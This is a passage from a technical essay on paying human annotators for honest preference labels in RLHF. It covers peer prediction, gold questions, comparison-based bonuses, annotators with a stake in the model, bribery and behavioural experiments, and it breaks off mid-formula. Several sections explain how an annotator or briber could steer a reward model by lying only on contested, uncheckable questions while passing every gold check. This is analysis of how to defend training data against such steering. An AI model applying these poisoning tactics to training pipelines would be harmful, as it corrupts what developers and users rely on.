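| Both read, but one reverses every answer | 0.18 | 0.38 | −0.20 |

If careful reading costs \$0.20 per response, a point of reward must be worth at least \$0.98 to make it worthwhile. This minimum rises quickly as answers become more predictable. If 99 percent of responses were acceptable, two careful annotators would earn only 0.013 points, and a point would have to be worth about \$16.

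Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium of their payment scheme and that no other equilibrium pays more, even if annotators differ in ability and change strategy from question to question. If each question also has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted annotator who is right more than half the time, careful honesty is essentially the only equilibrium. Their model assumes that each question has a true answer and that an annotator who makes no effort can only guess.

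### Payments for comparisons

Dasgupta and Ghosh's method also assumes that the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. Comparisons of outputs for the same prompt break this assumption, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) base a payment scheme on this connection in *Carrot and Stick*.

Suppose annotator $i$ compares A with B, annotator $j$ compares C with B, and annotator $k$ compares C with A. Each reports 1 for preferring the first output named and −1 for preferring the second. Annotator $i$ receives

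$$s_is_j - s_is_k,$$

which is a bonus for giving the same report as $j$ and a penalty for giving the same report as $k$. If $i$ prefers A to B, that is evidence that A is strong and B is weak. Output C is then more likely to beat B than to beat A, so an honest $i$ expects to match $j$ more often than $k$.

For example, suppose all quality orders of the three outputs are equally likely beforehand, an output beats the next best one 70 percent of the time, and the best beats the worst 85 percent of the time. After preferring A to B, annotator $i$ should believe that C beats B with probability 57 percent and beats A with probability 43 percent. The average payment is 0.27 for an honest report and −0.27 for a false one. If everyone reports 1 without reading, the bonus and the penalty cancel and nobody earns anything.

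Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium in which everyone behaves the same way pays more. Reversing every answer pays the same, because the formula's value doesn't change when all three reports switch sign. The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C. Developers also need comparisons that form suitable triples, which can require up to six times as many comparisons as they would otherwise collect.

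They tested the scheme on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people, whom they chose for their similar backgrounds to avoid large violations of the assumption. Over 75 percent would have earned a positive payment with their real rankings, compared with about half when random answers replaced everyone's. The test shows that the payments favour real opinions over random answers, but it can't show whether they make people honest, because nobody in the dataset was responding to them.

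Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, return to plain agreement and show that it can work for rankings. Each annotator ranks several outputs, and their ranking is compared with another annotator's. They earn a point for every pair of outputs that the two rankings put in the same order and lose a point for every pair ordered differently. The eBay buyer's problem doesn't arise, because nobody has a reason to favour one output before reading the outputs. An annotator who judges A better than B should therefore expect others to be more likely to agree than to disagree.

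Under their assumptions, honesty raises the average payment, and an honest annotator is also at least as likely as one who lies to earn any given amount or more. This matters when a firm rehires only annotators above a minimum score, because they then care about passing the minimum and not about their average. To stop everyone from submitting the same fixed ranking, the developer shuffles and rephrases the outputs for each annotator. In the first table, shuffling would reduce what an annotator earns by always choosing the first output from \$1.00 to \$0.50, which is less than the \$0.62 earned by reading carefully.

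Chen and colleagues also ran simulations that varied the quality of one annotator's judgments. Relative to its random variation, their payment followed quality more closely than six alternatives, including the 2024 bonus-penalty scheme. On the sushi data, real rankings generally earned more than random ones, but not at every threshold. The method can score a pair only if at least two people have ranked it, so it is less suited to the usual practice of sending most pairs to one person.

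In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) propose an RLHF scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement. Their model covers both effort and honesty, and they define three properties that a good scheme should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, $\omega$-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. Judging by their names, these mean that blind agreement should not be an equilibrium, honesty should be nearly optimal when others are honest, and effort should be rewarded. But in the abstract they only "hope to prove" these guarantees, and no later version with proofs appears to be available.

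### Agreeing on something easy to see

Shuffling hides which output came first, but annotators can still see which one is longer. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016; journal version 2019), Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that such easily observed signals defeat comparison schemes in general. Their main example is peer grading, where students can judge essays by length, formatting or grammatical mistakes without reading them properly.

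Annotators who choose the longer output earn well under the schemes that remove the gain from blind agreement. The table uses the earlier examples and assumes two equally likely answers for the first scheme.

| Scheme | Everyone reads carefully, before the cost of reading | Everyone chooses the longer output |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement minus chance | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Bonus-penalty | 0.27 | 0.67 |

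Annotators earn more by judging length than by reading carefully, because they always agree about length, while careful readers sometimes disagree. The proofs that honesty pays most are correct, but they assume that annotators can observe only what the developer wants to know.

Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can always avoid this problem if it uses only the annotators' reports, without prior knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. Suppose lengths follow the same statistical pattern as careful judgments. The developer can't tell the two apart and must pay the same for both, so annotators who go by length earn as much while saving the effort of reading. Real features needn't match the pattern exactly, and the theorem shows only that bad cases exist for every scheme, but the table suggests that they are not hard to find.

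### Spot checks with and without peer comparison

Gao and colleagues propose that a trusted evaluator judge a random sample of the questions. Annotators earn a bonus for agreeing with the evaluator on those questions and receive a flat payment for the rest. Honesty can then be an annotator's best strategy whatever the others do, because nobody's pay depends on the others' answers. Gao and colleagues also show that replacing the flat payment with one of the comparison schemes can require the evaluator to check more questions.

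Suppose an annotator earns \$10 for matching the evaluator on a checked question. Careful annotators match 90 percent of the time, and those who choose the longer output match 60 percent of the time. Reading costs \$0.20 per question. If unchecked questions pay a flat rate, the bonus condition for gold questions requires the developer to check about 7 percent of questions. Now suppose unchecked questions instead pay the agreement-minus-chance reward, worth \$1 per point. The developer must then check 12 percent before annotators earn as much, after the cost of reading, when they all read carefully as when they all choose by length. At that rate, choosing by length is still an equilibrium, because an annotator who starts reading alone will agree with the others less often. The developer must check 18 percent to remove that equilibrium.

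By the general theorem, adding a comparison scheme can't reduce the number of checks if going by the low-effort signal is an equilibrium that everyone prefers to honesty when nothing is checked and effort is no burden. Gao and colleagues show that this condition holds for every scheme of this kind they knew of, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's, under certain assumptions about the low-effort signal and the payment for checked answers.

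Dasgupta and Ghosh argued that random checks waste too much effort at the scale needed to motivate people, and that a developer can verify only a tiny fraction of the answers. The \$10 example suggests a partial solution, since a bonus of \$100 would cut the share of answers checked to about 0.7 percent. But Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost nothing, as with grades, points or badges. A developer who pays in money may prefer smaller bonuses even if they require more checks, and Gao and colleagues' theorem doesn't show which approach costs less overall.

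Another reply is that annotators have to settle on the same low-effort signal. Chen, Feng and Yu argue that annotators are unlikely to coordinate well enough for different people to follow different rules. Choosing the longer output takes much less coordination, because everyone follows the same simple rule, and annotators could each arrive at it by noticing which answers earn more. Chen and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that their ranking scheme would work less well if annotators had such signals. A developer could compare only outputs of similar length, but would have to guess which other features annotators might use.

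The spot-check argument is weakest when the developer wants to know what the public prefers, because spot checks, like gold questions, need a right answer. Schemes that compare annotators' answers can still be used then, but they usually assume that people are judging the same underlying quality, which may not be true.

### When annotators hold different values

Suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer brief answers and 20 percent prefer thorough ones, and everyone reads carefully. Each pair contains one brief answer and one thorough answer, in random order.

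| Scheme | Honest member of the majority | Honest member of the minority | Minority member who copies the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Agreement minus chance | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bonus-penalty | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

The bonus-penalty row assumes three outputs of different lengths. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help the minority, because it depends only on how often people choose each position, which is half the time for everyone. Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge the problem with an example about phones, where early adopters want innovation and late adopters want stability and low prices. An early adopter whose payment depends on two late adopters' answers may gain by lying. The 2026 ranking scheme allows some annotators to be more accurate than others, but assumes they are all judging the same underlying order.

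Prelec designed the Bayesian truth serum for people who expect to be in the minority. Suppose 20 percent of people like thorough answers. They predict that 30 percent share their taste, and everyone else predicts 15 percent. The geometric average of the predictions is about 17 percent, below the true share, so the first part of the score gives honest members of the minority 0.15 and the majority −0.02. If everyone already knows that the split is 80–20, both groups get zero for that part whatever they answer, so the minority neither gains nor loses by being honest. The method needs many people to answer the same question, which a public consultation on a few principles could arrange more easily than a team labelling thousands of different pairs.

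The developer could instead compare annotators only with others who share their values, but it would first have to find out which annotators those are. If it asked, people in the minority could claim to belong to the larger group and copy its answers. Under the other three schemes, once enough of them did so, the data would show nearly unanimous support for brief answers, and the reward model would learn almost nothing about the 20 percent who wanted thorough ones.

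## When annotators care about the model more than their pay

Every payment scheme so far works by changing what annotators earn, so it works only on people who care about their earnings. An annotator who wants the model to favour one side of a political dispute may gladly accept less pay to make that happen.

### When steering is worth the lost pay

Put annotator $i$'s value for the trained model on a scale from 0 for the worst possible model to 1 for the best, and let $w_i$ be the amount of money this annotator would give up to get the best model instead of the worst. Leaving out the cost of effort, the annotator's payoff is

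$$u_i = p_i + w_iJ_i(\pi).$$

A lie is worthwhile if

$$w_i\,\Delta J_i > \Delta p_i,$$

where $\Delta J_i$ is the expected gain from steering the model and $\Delta p_i$ is the expected loss of pay. A contractor who will never use the model has a $w_i$ near zero, while a committed campaigner's may run to thousands of dollars.

Most RLHF papers study annotators who care only about their pay and effort, or only about the finished model. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* studies the first kind, and Kleine Buening and colleagues study the second. Sun and colleagues model people who care about both money and the model's value, but those people are customers who pay the developer.

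For a single label, suppose the developer checks it with probability $q$ and pays a bonus $B$ if it matches the reference answer. An honest label matches with probability $m$, and the opposite label matches with probability $1-m$. If a false label raises the annotator's value for the model by $g$ on average, lying pays when

$$w_i\,g > qB(2m-1).$$

With a \$5 bonus and one question in ten checked, a false label costs the annotator \$0.40 on average on a question where honest labels match 90 percent of the time, \$0.10 where they match 60 percent of the time, and nothing where they match half the time.

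### Passing every check

Gold questions need near-certain answers, so they come from the clear part of the data. An annotator who wants to steer the model can answer every clear question honestly and lie only on the contested ones.

Suppose an annotator who supports rent control labels 1,000 pairs of answers. In 900 of them one answer is clearly better, and the developer hides 100 gold questions among these. The other 100 pairs are about rent control, and the guidelines ask which answer is more balanced. The annotator thinks the answer favouring rent control is more balanced in 50 of these 100 pairs, but chooses it in all of them.

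| | Honest | 50 false labels on clear questions | 50 false labels on rent control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on gold questions | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Average bonus | \$450 | \$428 | \$450 |
| Labels that favour rent control | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Comparing every label with the designers' own judgments might not expose the annotator either. Even if the designers disagreed with all 100 rent-control labels, overall agreement would be 81 percent, above the 75 percent threshold that Coyne reports for InstructGPT. At that threshold, an annotator who is 90 percent accurate on clear questions could oppose the designers on one question in six.

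The developer could write gold questions about rent control, for example a pair in which the answer favouring it contains an invented statistic. This would catch someone who picks a side without reading. A careful liar would read each pair, reject the faulty answer and lie on the others, keeping most of their influence. Choosing the same side 100 times out of 100 looks suspicious, but an honest annotator with firm views could do the same. Paying annotators for agreeing with each other would make lying cost them money, but honest people in the minority would lose just as much.

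### One voice among thousands

The annotator's gain from these lies depends on their share of the labels. When labels contain little randomness, pooled RLHF comes close to the lottery over annotators in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, so someone with a thousandth of the weight has about a thousandth of the influence overall.

Their influence on a narrow topic can be much larger. Suppose 1,000 annotators supply a million labels, but only 400 of them are about rent control, and the annotator in the example supplied 100 of those. That is 0.01 percent of all labels but 25 percent of those on rent control. If everyone else splits evenly, the 50 false labels raise the share favouring rent control from 50 to 62.5 percent. A model that always gives its top-scoring answer could then switch from always opposing rent control to always favouring it.

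If the developer takes a majority vote on each question, one false label changes the result only when the other labels tie. The table gives the chance of a tie when annotators label independently.

| Other labels on the question | Opinion split 50–50 | Opinion split 60–40 | Opinion split 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48% | 18% |
| 10 | 25% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 8% | 1% | Practically none |
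| 1,000 | 2.5% | Practically none | Practically none |

A lie is therefore most likely to change the result on an evenly contested question with few labels, and evenly contested questions are also the ones the developer can't check. Ghafouri and colleagues give some idea of how much the choice of annotators matters on such questions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Those annotators weren't necessarily strategic, but a strategic annotator would be trying to move the same unstable averages.

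The developer can limit how many labels one person supplies on each topic. With a limit of five, the rent-control supporter could move the share of favourable labels by about 0.6 percentage points instead of 12.5. However, the developer has to identify the sensitive topics before assigning the work, and a reward model may apply what it learns from labels on neighbouring topics, such as housing subsidies, to rent control.

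Annotators who coordinate have more influence. Five who vote together on an evenly contested question with 100 other labels decide the result 38 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for one. Each of them also benefits from the others' lies. Suppose a false label on a checkable question is worth \$0.10 to every supporter of a cause and costs the person who gives it \$0.40 in expected pay. Nobody would lie alone, but if five supporters lie together, each gains \$0.50 and loses \$0.40. Each would do better by telling the truth while the other four lie, so the five have to trust each other. One person with five accounts would not lie here, because they would gain \$0.50 in total and lose \$2. Supporters don't need to coordinate on questions that the developer can't check, because lying doesn't reduce their pay.

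Some groups coordinate to raise their pay. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, study how to prevent this in schemes like peer prediction. If all raters collude and can pay each other, no scheme works, because the group gives whichever reports earn the most in total. If they can't pay each other and must all follow the same strategy, four raters are enough to make honesty the only symmetric equilibrium. The scheme pays well for agreeing with all but one of the other raters and nothing for unanimous agreement.

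### Experts with a stake in the decision

Outside RLHF, researchers have studied how to get honest forecasts from people who care about the decisions based on those forecasts. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback.

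Suppose the mayor chooses the hall if the forecast is 50 percent or more, and the forecaster gets a \$100 kickback when she does. The forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30 percent. The mayor pays \$1,000 minus \$1,000 times the squared error, a proper scoring rule, so reporting 50 percent instead of 30 costs the forecaster \$40 on average. Lying is still worth it because it brings in \$100. If the mayor also deducts \$100 from the payment whenever she chooses the hall, the deduction cancels the kickback, and the forecaster only loses money by lying.

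Boutilier proves that honesty is optimal for every possible belief if and only if the payment equals a proper scoring rule minus the expert's own benefit from the decision. Larger rewards for accuracy are not enough. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 49 percent, reporting 50 costs only \$0.10 under the original payment and still wins the kickback. This lie does little harm, though, because the mayor is almost indifferent between the two places at that point. Boutilier therefore suggests making penalties for inaccuracy steepest near the thresholds where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

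The decision maker rarely knows the expert's interests exactly. Suppose she knows the expert's benefit from each decision only to within a range of width $\delta$, and deducts an estimate of that benefit from the expert's pay. If she takes her estimate from the same point in every range, such as the midpoint, the expert can gain at most $\delta$ by lying. If she uses different points in different ranges, the limit is $2\delta$. Keeping the decision rule secret also reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it.

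An expert who expects to get their preferred decision anyway may refuse to take part. To prevent this, the decision maker may have to pay up to the largest difference her decision could make to the expert. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose interests match the decision maker's, who have little stake in the decision, or who have to answer as part of their job. When several experts revise a forecast in turn, the subsidy needed to keep them honest and willing to take part generally grows in proportion to the number of experts.

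To apply this to RLHF, a developer would have to deduct $w_iJ_i(\pi)$ from each annotator's pay, charging the rent-control supporter more as the model became more favourable to rent control. The developer would need to know how much each annotator cares about the model. The scoring rule also needs an observable outcome, like whether it rained, and there is no such outcome when annotators disagree about which answer is more balanced.

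Prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, face the same problem when a trader wants to influence the people who watch the price. The model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) predicts that manipulation can move prices even in the long run, but that later traders partly undo it. Annotators can't correct one another this way, because they usually can't see or profit from each other's false labels. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that much of the evidence for these markets' accuracy comes from platforms that strictly limited each trader's stake. Limiting each annotator's labels per topic similarly limits one person's influence.

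*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies traders who vote on the outcome they are betting on. A developer creates a similar conflict by paying annotators to match a majority that includes their own labels.

### Capping the gain and covering the rest with pay

The developer can avoid estimating every annotator's interests by limiting what anyone can gain. Under an approximately strategyproof rule that caps the gain at $\varepsilon$, a lie is worth at most $w_i\varepsilon$ to the annotator. If every lie also costs at least $D$ in expected pay, honesty is best whenever

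$$D > w_i\,\varepsilon.$$

Pay here serves the same purpose as the occasional punishment in Nissim and colleagues' scheme. The table gives the largest stake $w_i$ that each combination covers.

| Limit on the gain, $\varepsilon$ | Every lie costs \$1 | Every lie costs \$20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | \$2 | \$40 |
| 0.05 | \$20 | \$400 |
| 0.005 | \$200 | \$4,000 |

It is hard to make every lie cost at least $D$, because one false label costs the annotator much less than a hundred false labels. Differential privacy for single labels solves this problem. If each label has a privacy parameter $\varepsilon_L$, the sharper bound from the section on privacy implies that $n$ false labels are worth at most $n\,w_i\varepsilon_L/2$ to the annotator. Honesty is therefore best if each false label costs the annotator more than $w_i\varepsilon_L/2$, regardless of how many they give. With $\varepsilon_L = 0.01$,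 a loss of \$0.40 per false label covers stakes $w_i$ of up to \$80. This holds even for an annotator who supplies 1,000 labels, for whom the privacy guarantee alone would give no useful limit.

On the contested questions, a false label costs the annotator nothing, so only the cap protects the developer. With the same privacy setting, the 50 false labels about rent control could be worth up to 24 percent of the annotator's stake. The limit for the Pessimistic Median is also weakest on topics that an annotator's comparisons barely cover.

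The developer could pay for answers to contested questions with a scheme that needs no reference answers, and raise the payments until they outweigh the annotators' other interests. Jurca and Faltings calculate what this costs in an example where customers review a plumber. A customer whose review matches another customer's earns \$2.62 if it is negative and \$1.54 if it is positive, which makes honesty worth \$1 more than lying. An honest customer earns about \$1.40 on average. If a rival plumber offered \$20 for a false review, the payments would have to be 20 times as large, or about \$28 per review. The website would have to offer every customer the higher payments, because it doesn't know who has had such an offer.

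Miller and colleagues also propose scaling up the payments to outweigh outside interests, but only those up to a size the designer chooses in advance. They warn that large payments may lead raters to put in more effort than their answers are worth.

### Bribes and unpaid users

An outsider can have a much larger stake in the model than any annotator. Suppose each annotator would pay \$10 for the best model, no one can gain more than 0.05 on the scale by lying, and a lie costs \$1 in expected pay. Lying then gains an annotator at most \$0.50, so no annotator has a reason to lie. But a company that would earn \$1 million from the best model can offer ten annotators \$2 each to lie. With a privacy parameter of 0.1 per annotator, the company could gain up to \$460,000 for \$20 without violating the guarantee. The real gain would probably be far smaller, but to rule out such bribes by pay alone,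 the developer would have to make each lie cost the annotator about \$50,000 in expected pay.

Miller and colleagues suggest choosing reviewers at random, keeping reports anonymous and excluding reviewers with a conflict of interest. Random selection makes it harder to know whom to bribe. Anonymity makes it harder to check that a bribed annotator has done what they were paid for, unless the annotator records their screen. Excluding people with a stake makes sense when annotators stand in for the designers, but in a public consultation those people are often the ones the developer most needs to hear from.

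Unpaid users have no pay to lose, so any gain from steering the model is enough to motivate them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) treats contracts, performance tests and gold questions as infeasible for ordinary anonymous users. It instead uses differences in quality between models to decide which users' choices to keep and how much weight to give them. This could filter out careless users, but someone who wants to steer the model can choose the better answer on ordinary questions and lie only on the topic they care about. The developer can limit how much each account contributes on a topic, but this helps only if people can't easily open more accounts.

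## Experiments that pay people for truthful answers

The payment schemes described so far assume that annotators work out which answers pay best and give those answers. Several experiments have tested this assumption by asking groups of people the same questions under different payment rules.

### Gold questions on preference data

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* includes a 2025 experiment with the kind of data that RLHF uses. The researchers recruited 90 annotators through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each annotator chose the safer of two responses to each of nine prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset. Two of the nine were gold questions. Everyone received a base payment, and annotators who got both gold questions right earned a bonus of half that amount. The researchers warned annotators in the instructions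 that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked like the other questions.

The gold questions were two pairs for which a reward model's predicted preference was above 99.99 percent. Half of the annotators saw these pairs unchanged, and the other half saw them with an added sentence telling them which response to select, like the attention checks in many surveys. On the remaining seven questions, a reward model gave more than 90 percent probability to the response that earlier annotators had preferred, so the researchers could count choosing the other response as a mistake.

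| Type of check | Accuracy of annotators who passed | Accuracy of annotators who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold questions separated careful annotators from careless ones better, but the evidence is weak. With only seven scored questions, one answer changes a person's score by 14 points, so the two gaps differ by less than a third of an answer per person. The paper reports no significance test. An annotator who guessed would also pass two gold questions a quarter of the time.

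The attention checks also had a flaw. The researchers chose at random which response the added sentence told annotators to select, so it was sometimes the harmful one. One check told annotators to select advice on humiliating an ex-partner online, although the general instructions asked for the safer response. Annotators who followed the general instructions failed that check.

The paper suggests that gold questions influence behaviour more strongly when they look like ordinary ones, but the design can't show this. Both groups could earn the same bonus, and there was no group without a bonus, so the gap may only reflect differences in how careful people are. All nine questions also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how annotators treat contested ones.

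### Letting workers skip questions

Workers who have to answer every question will guess when they are unsure. *Double or Nothing* (2014), by Shah and Zhou, proposes a bonus that discourages guessing. Workers may skip any question. Each correct answer to a gold question multiplies the bonus by $1/T$, skipping one leaves the bonus unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. If $T$ is 1/2, each correct answer doubles the bonus.

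Answering a question instead of skipping it multiplies a worker's expected bonus by $p/T$, where $p$ is the worker's probability of being right, so answering raises the expected bonus only if $p$ is above $T$. Suppose there are three gold questions, $T$ is 0.75 and the largest bonus is \$1. A worker who answers all three correctly gets \$1, one who skips one and gets the others right gets \$0.75, and one who makes a single mistake gets nothing. Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule makes honesty optimal and also pays the minimum to workers whose attempted gold answers are all wrong.

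They tested the rule on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, including labelling images and recognizing speech. For each task, 35 workers earned a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 worked under the skipping rule, and 35 used a version that also asked how confident they were. The comparison can't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of being allowed to skip, because the new conditions changed both.

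Shah and Zhou call the experiment preliminary. They don't expect workers to fully understand a payment rule after a handful of tasks worth a few dollars, and they doubt that moderately different bonuses would have changed the results much. They think the guarantee matters later, when workers have had time to look for ways to cheat, and an experiment this short can't test that.

### Players who learned to agree

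*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online test of peer prediction. It analyses the choices of nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers, who played children collecting sweets on Halloween. A house is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, and both otherwise give out gummy bears. Each player secretly receives one sweet from the same house and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check these claims, and pays each player based on what everyone claimed.

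Most games lasted 20 rounds. After each round, players saw a summary of the others' claims, but they couldn't talk to each other. Each player's bonus was their average pay per round, between \$0.10 and \$1.50.

| Payment rule | Games that ended in uninformative agreement | Games that ended with everyone truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Three players; matching on M&M's pays most | About 46% on M&M's | 5% |
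| Three players; matching on either sweet pays the same | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players; identical claims are not an equilibrium | Under 5% on a fixed split of claims | None |
| Four players; identical claims pay very little | Under 2% | None |

Under the first rule, an honest group would have earned \$0.91 per round on average, but the players earned \$1.13. Under the second, players settled on reporting gummy bears because they were slightly more common, and some explained this in the exit survey. The two four-player rules, which follow Jurca and Faltings' ideas for preventing such agreement, did prevent it but didn't make people honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players gave nearly random answers.

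A fifth group played alone for a flat \$0.90 per round, and two thirds of them told the truth in every round. Only 15 to 20 percent of players did so under the first, third and fourth rules. In this game, a flat payment with no incentive for truthfulness worked better than peer prediction.

Labelling differs from this game in ways that could favour peer prediction. Players could see their sweet without effort, while an annotator has to read two answers to form an opinion, and flat pay gives no reason to do so. Gao, Mao and colleagues say that peer prediction may work better where honesty takes much more effort than strategy. In a later online experiment with a related scheme called peer betting, payments encouraged people to acquire costly information. The Halloween players also stayed in the same small group throughout, which helped them learn to agree. This would be harder for annotators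 who never see each other's labels.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that experiments disagree about whether people settle on uninformative answers, but calls the evidence that the problem matters compelling. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of more than 25 mechanisms, finds the evidence from human subjects limited and generally weak, partly because most mechanisms are too complex to explain to participants. The review discusses a 2020 experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers made forecasts, some of them under peer prediction payments. Every group's average error was higher than random guessing would give, so the experiment can hardly show which payments improve forecasts.

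### Testing the Bayesian truth serum

When Gao, Mao and colleagues reviewed the field in 2014, they knew of only one earlier experiment designed to evaluate a peer prediction scheme's incentives, and it tested Prelec's Bayesian truth serum. In that experiment, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. Respondents under the truth serum admitted to more of them than a control group.

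Nobody knows how many of the psychologists had really done these things, so more admissions mean more honesty only if people rarely confess to things they haven't done. That assumption is reasonable for misconduct, but there is no similar one for preference labels. If annotators paid this way chose longer answers more often, a developer couldn't tell whether they had become more or less honest.

The survey also does not show why people admitted more. They may have responded to the scoring formula, or just to the idea that honest answers earn more.

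### When an explanation makes reports less truthful

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, separated these two influences in an experiment on the binarized scoring rule, a popular way to pay people for stating a probability. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and students at the University of Pittsburgh reported the chance $q$ that it was red. A student won \$8 with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the urn was red and $1-q^2$ if it was blue. The overall chance of winning is highest when $q$ is the student's true belief.

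In each of ten rounds, the researchers told students the true chance, for example 8 in 10, and first asked them to report it back. Any other number was a false report. All students learned that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. About 60 students took part in each condition, and the conditions differed only in what else students learned about the payment.

| What students learned about the payment | False reports | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
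|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also a description of how the computer decides who wins | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Also the exact chances for every report, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Also the exact chances for every report, without a calculator | 41.5% | 52.8% |

Students who saw the exact chances tended to move their reports toward 50 percent, perhaps because this made their chance of winning depend less on which urn came up. If the true chance of red is 80 percent, an honest student wins 96 percent of the time when the urn is red and 36 percent when it is blue, or 84 percent overall. Reporting 70 percent changes these figures to 91, 51 and 83 percent. The student gives up one percentage point overall, worth 8 cents, to gain 15 points if the urn is blue. Some students wrote that they stayed at or near 50 percent because it gave them a 75 percent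 chance of winning with either urn.

Danz and colleagues also waited until after each round to show one group the chance of winning their reports had earned. False reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. In another test, students chose directly among the pairs of winning chances instead of reporting beliefs. Most still didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance, so confusion about how to report a belief can't fully explain the results.

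The distortion can hide real differences between people. The researchers repeated a well-known study of confidence with 147 students in California, who estimated their chances of winning an arithmetic contest. When students weren't given the exact chances, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. When students were given them, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. A developer who used such a rule to measure how strongly annotators feel could conclude that two groups nearly agree when they don't.

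Other payment rules have the same problem. When Danz and colleagues tested the older quadratic scoring rule, explaining the incentives raised the share of false reports from 25.6 to 39.2 percent. In her 2022 conference slides, *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Christina Sun reports a similar increase for a third method and attributes it to misunderstanding. In a 2024 review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. The participants in these experiments were mostly students with small sums at stake, and none had a reason to mislead the researchers.

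### Rules that annotators cannot follow

Few annotators could work out why honesty is optimal under the Pessimistic Median or a VCG charge, but the urn experiment suggests that a developer could simply tell them that it is. Of the 60 students who were told only this, only one asked to see the exact rule afterwards.

But annotators may not trust such a statement for long. False reports rose within ten rounds once students saw what their answers earned, and annotators may work for months. Gao, Mao and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers constantly compare notes in online forums, so some would probably figure out how the payments work. The statement must also be true, which under peer prediction depends on the other annotators being honest. Danz and colleagues are themselves uneasy about hiding incentives from the people who are supposed to respond to them.

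A payment rule that is easy to understand helps only if honest answers clearly pay more. The Halloween game was easy to follow, and 79 percent of the workers who took the comprehension quiz passed it. Many of them used what they understood to find the answer that paid best, which wasn't the honest one.

Rules based on squared error also penalize small lies very little. In Hao and Duan's scheme, which rewards accurate annotators with influence, an annotator whose report is off by 0.1 loses only an extra 0.1 percent of their weight per round when the step size is 0.1. People who habitually hedge or exaggerate would hardly notice. A bonus for a correct choice between two responses is easier to understand and leaves no middle answer. Danz and colleagues make a similar point about the original confidence study, which paid participants \$1 for correctly guessing their rank.

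### No stake in the model

None of these experiments gave participants a stake in a trained model. Only the gold-question experiment used preference data for language models, and its annotators were working for a bonus. The results are therefore evidence about people who want to save effort or earn more, but not about people who want to steer the model. The experiments also didn't test rules that work without payments, such as the median.

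Researchers could give participants a stake in the outcome by assigning each one a favourite answer and paying them whenever the trained model gives it. They could then compare how often people mislabel under ordinary RLHF and under a strategyproof rule. Some participants could see the rule and the other labels, while others see neither. This would show whether people discover lies such as ranking a rival answer lower than they think it deserves, and how much they need to know to do so.

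## Training experiments with misreported feedback

Training experiments involve a trained model but no live participants. Researchers simulate the annotators or alter the labels themselves, then measure the effect on the model or on the welfare it would produce.

### Two groups that share one model

Sun and colleagues tested their charge for influence on two tasks with the open language model LLAMA2-7B. In the first, a chat assistant served one group that cared about harmlessness and another that cared about humor. In the second, a model summarized Reddit posts for one group that cared about overall quality and another that cared about faithfulness to the post. A separate reward model represented each group. The groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

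Group 1 tried two lies. It either overstated its size or exaggerated its preferences by reporting

$$\beta r_1 + (1-\beta)r_2,$$

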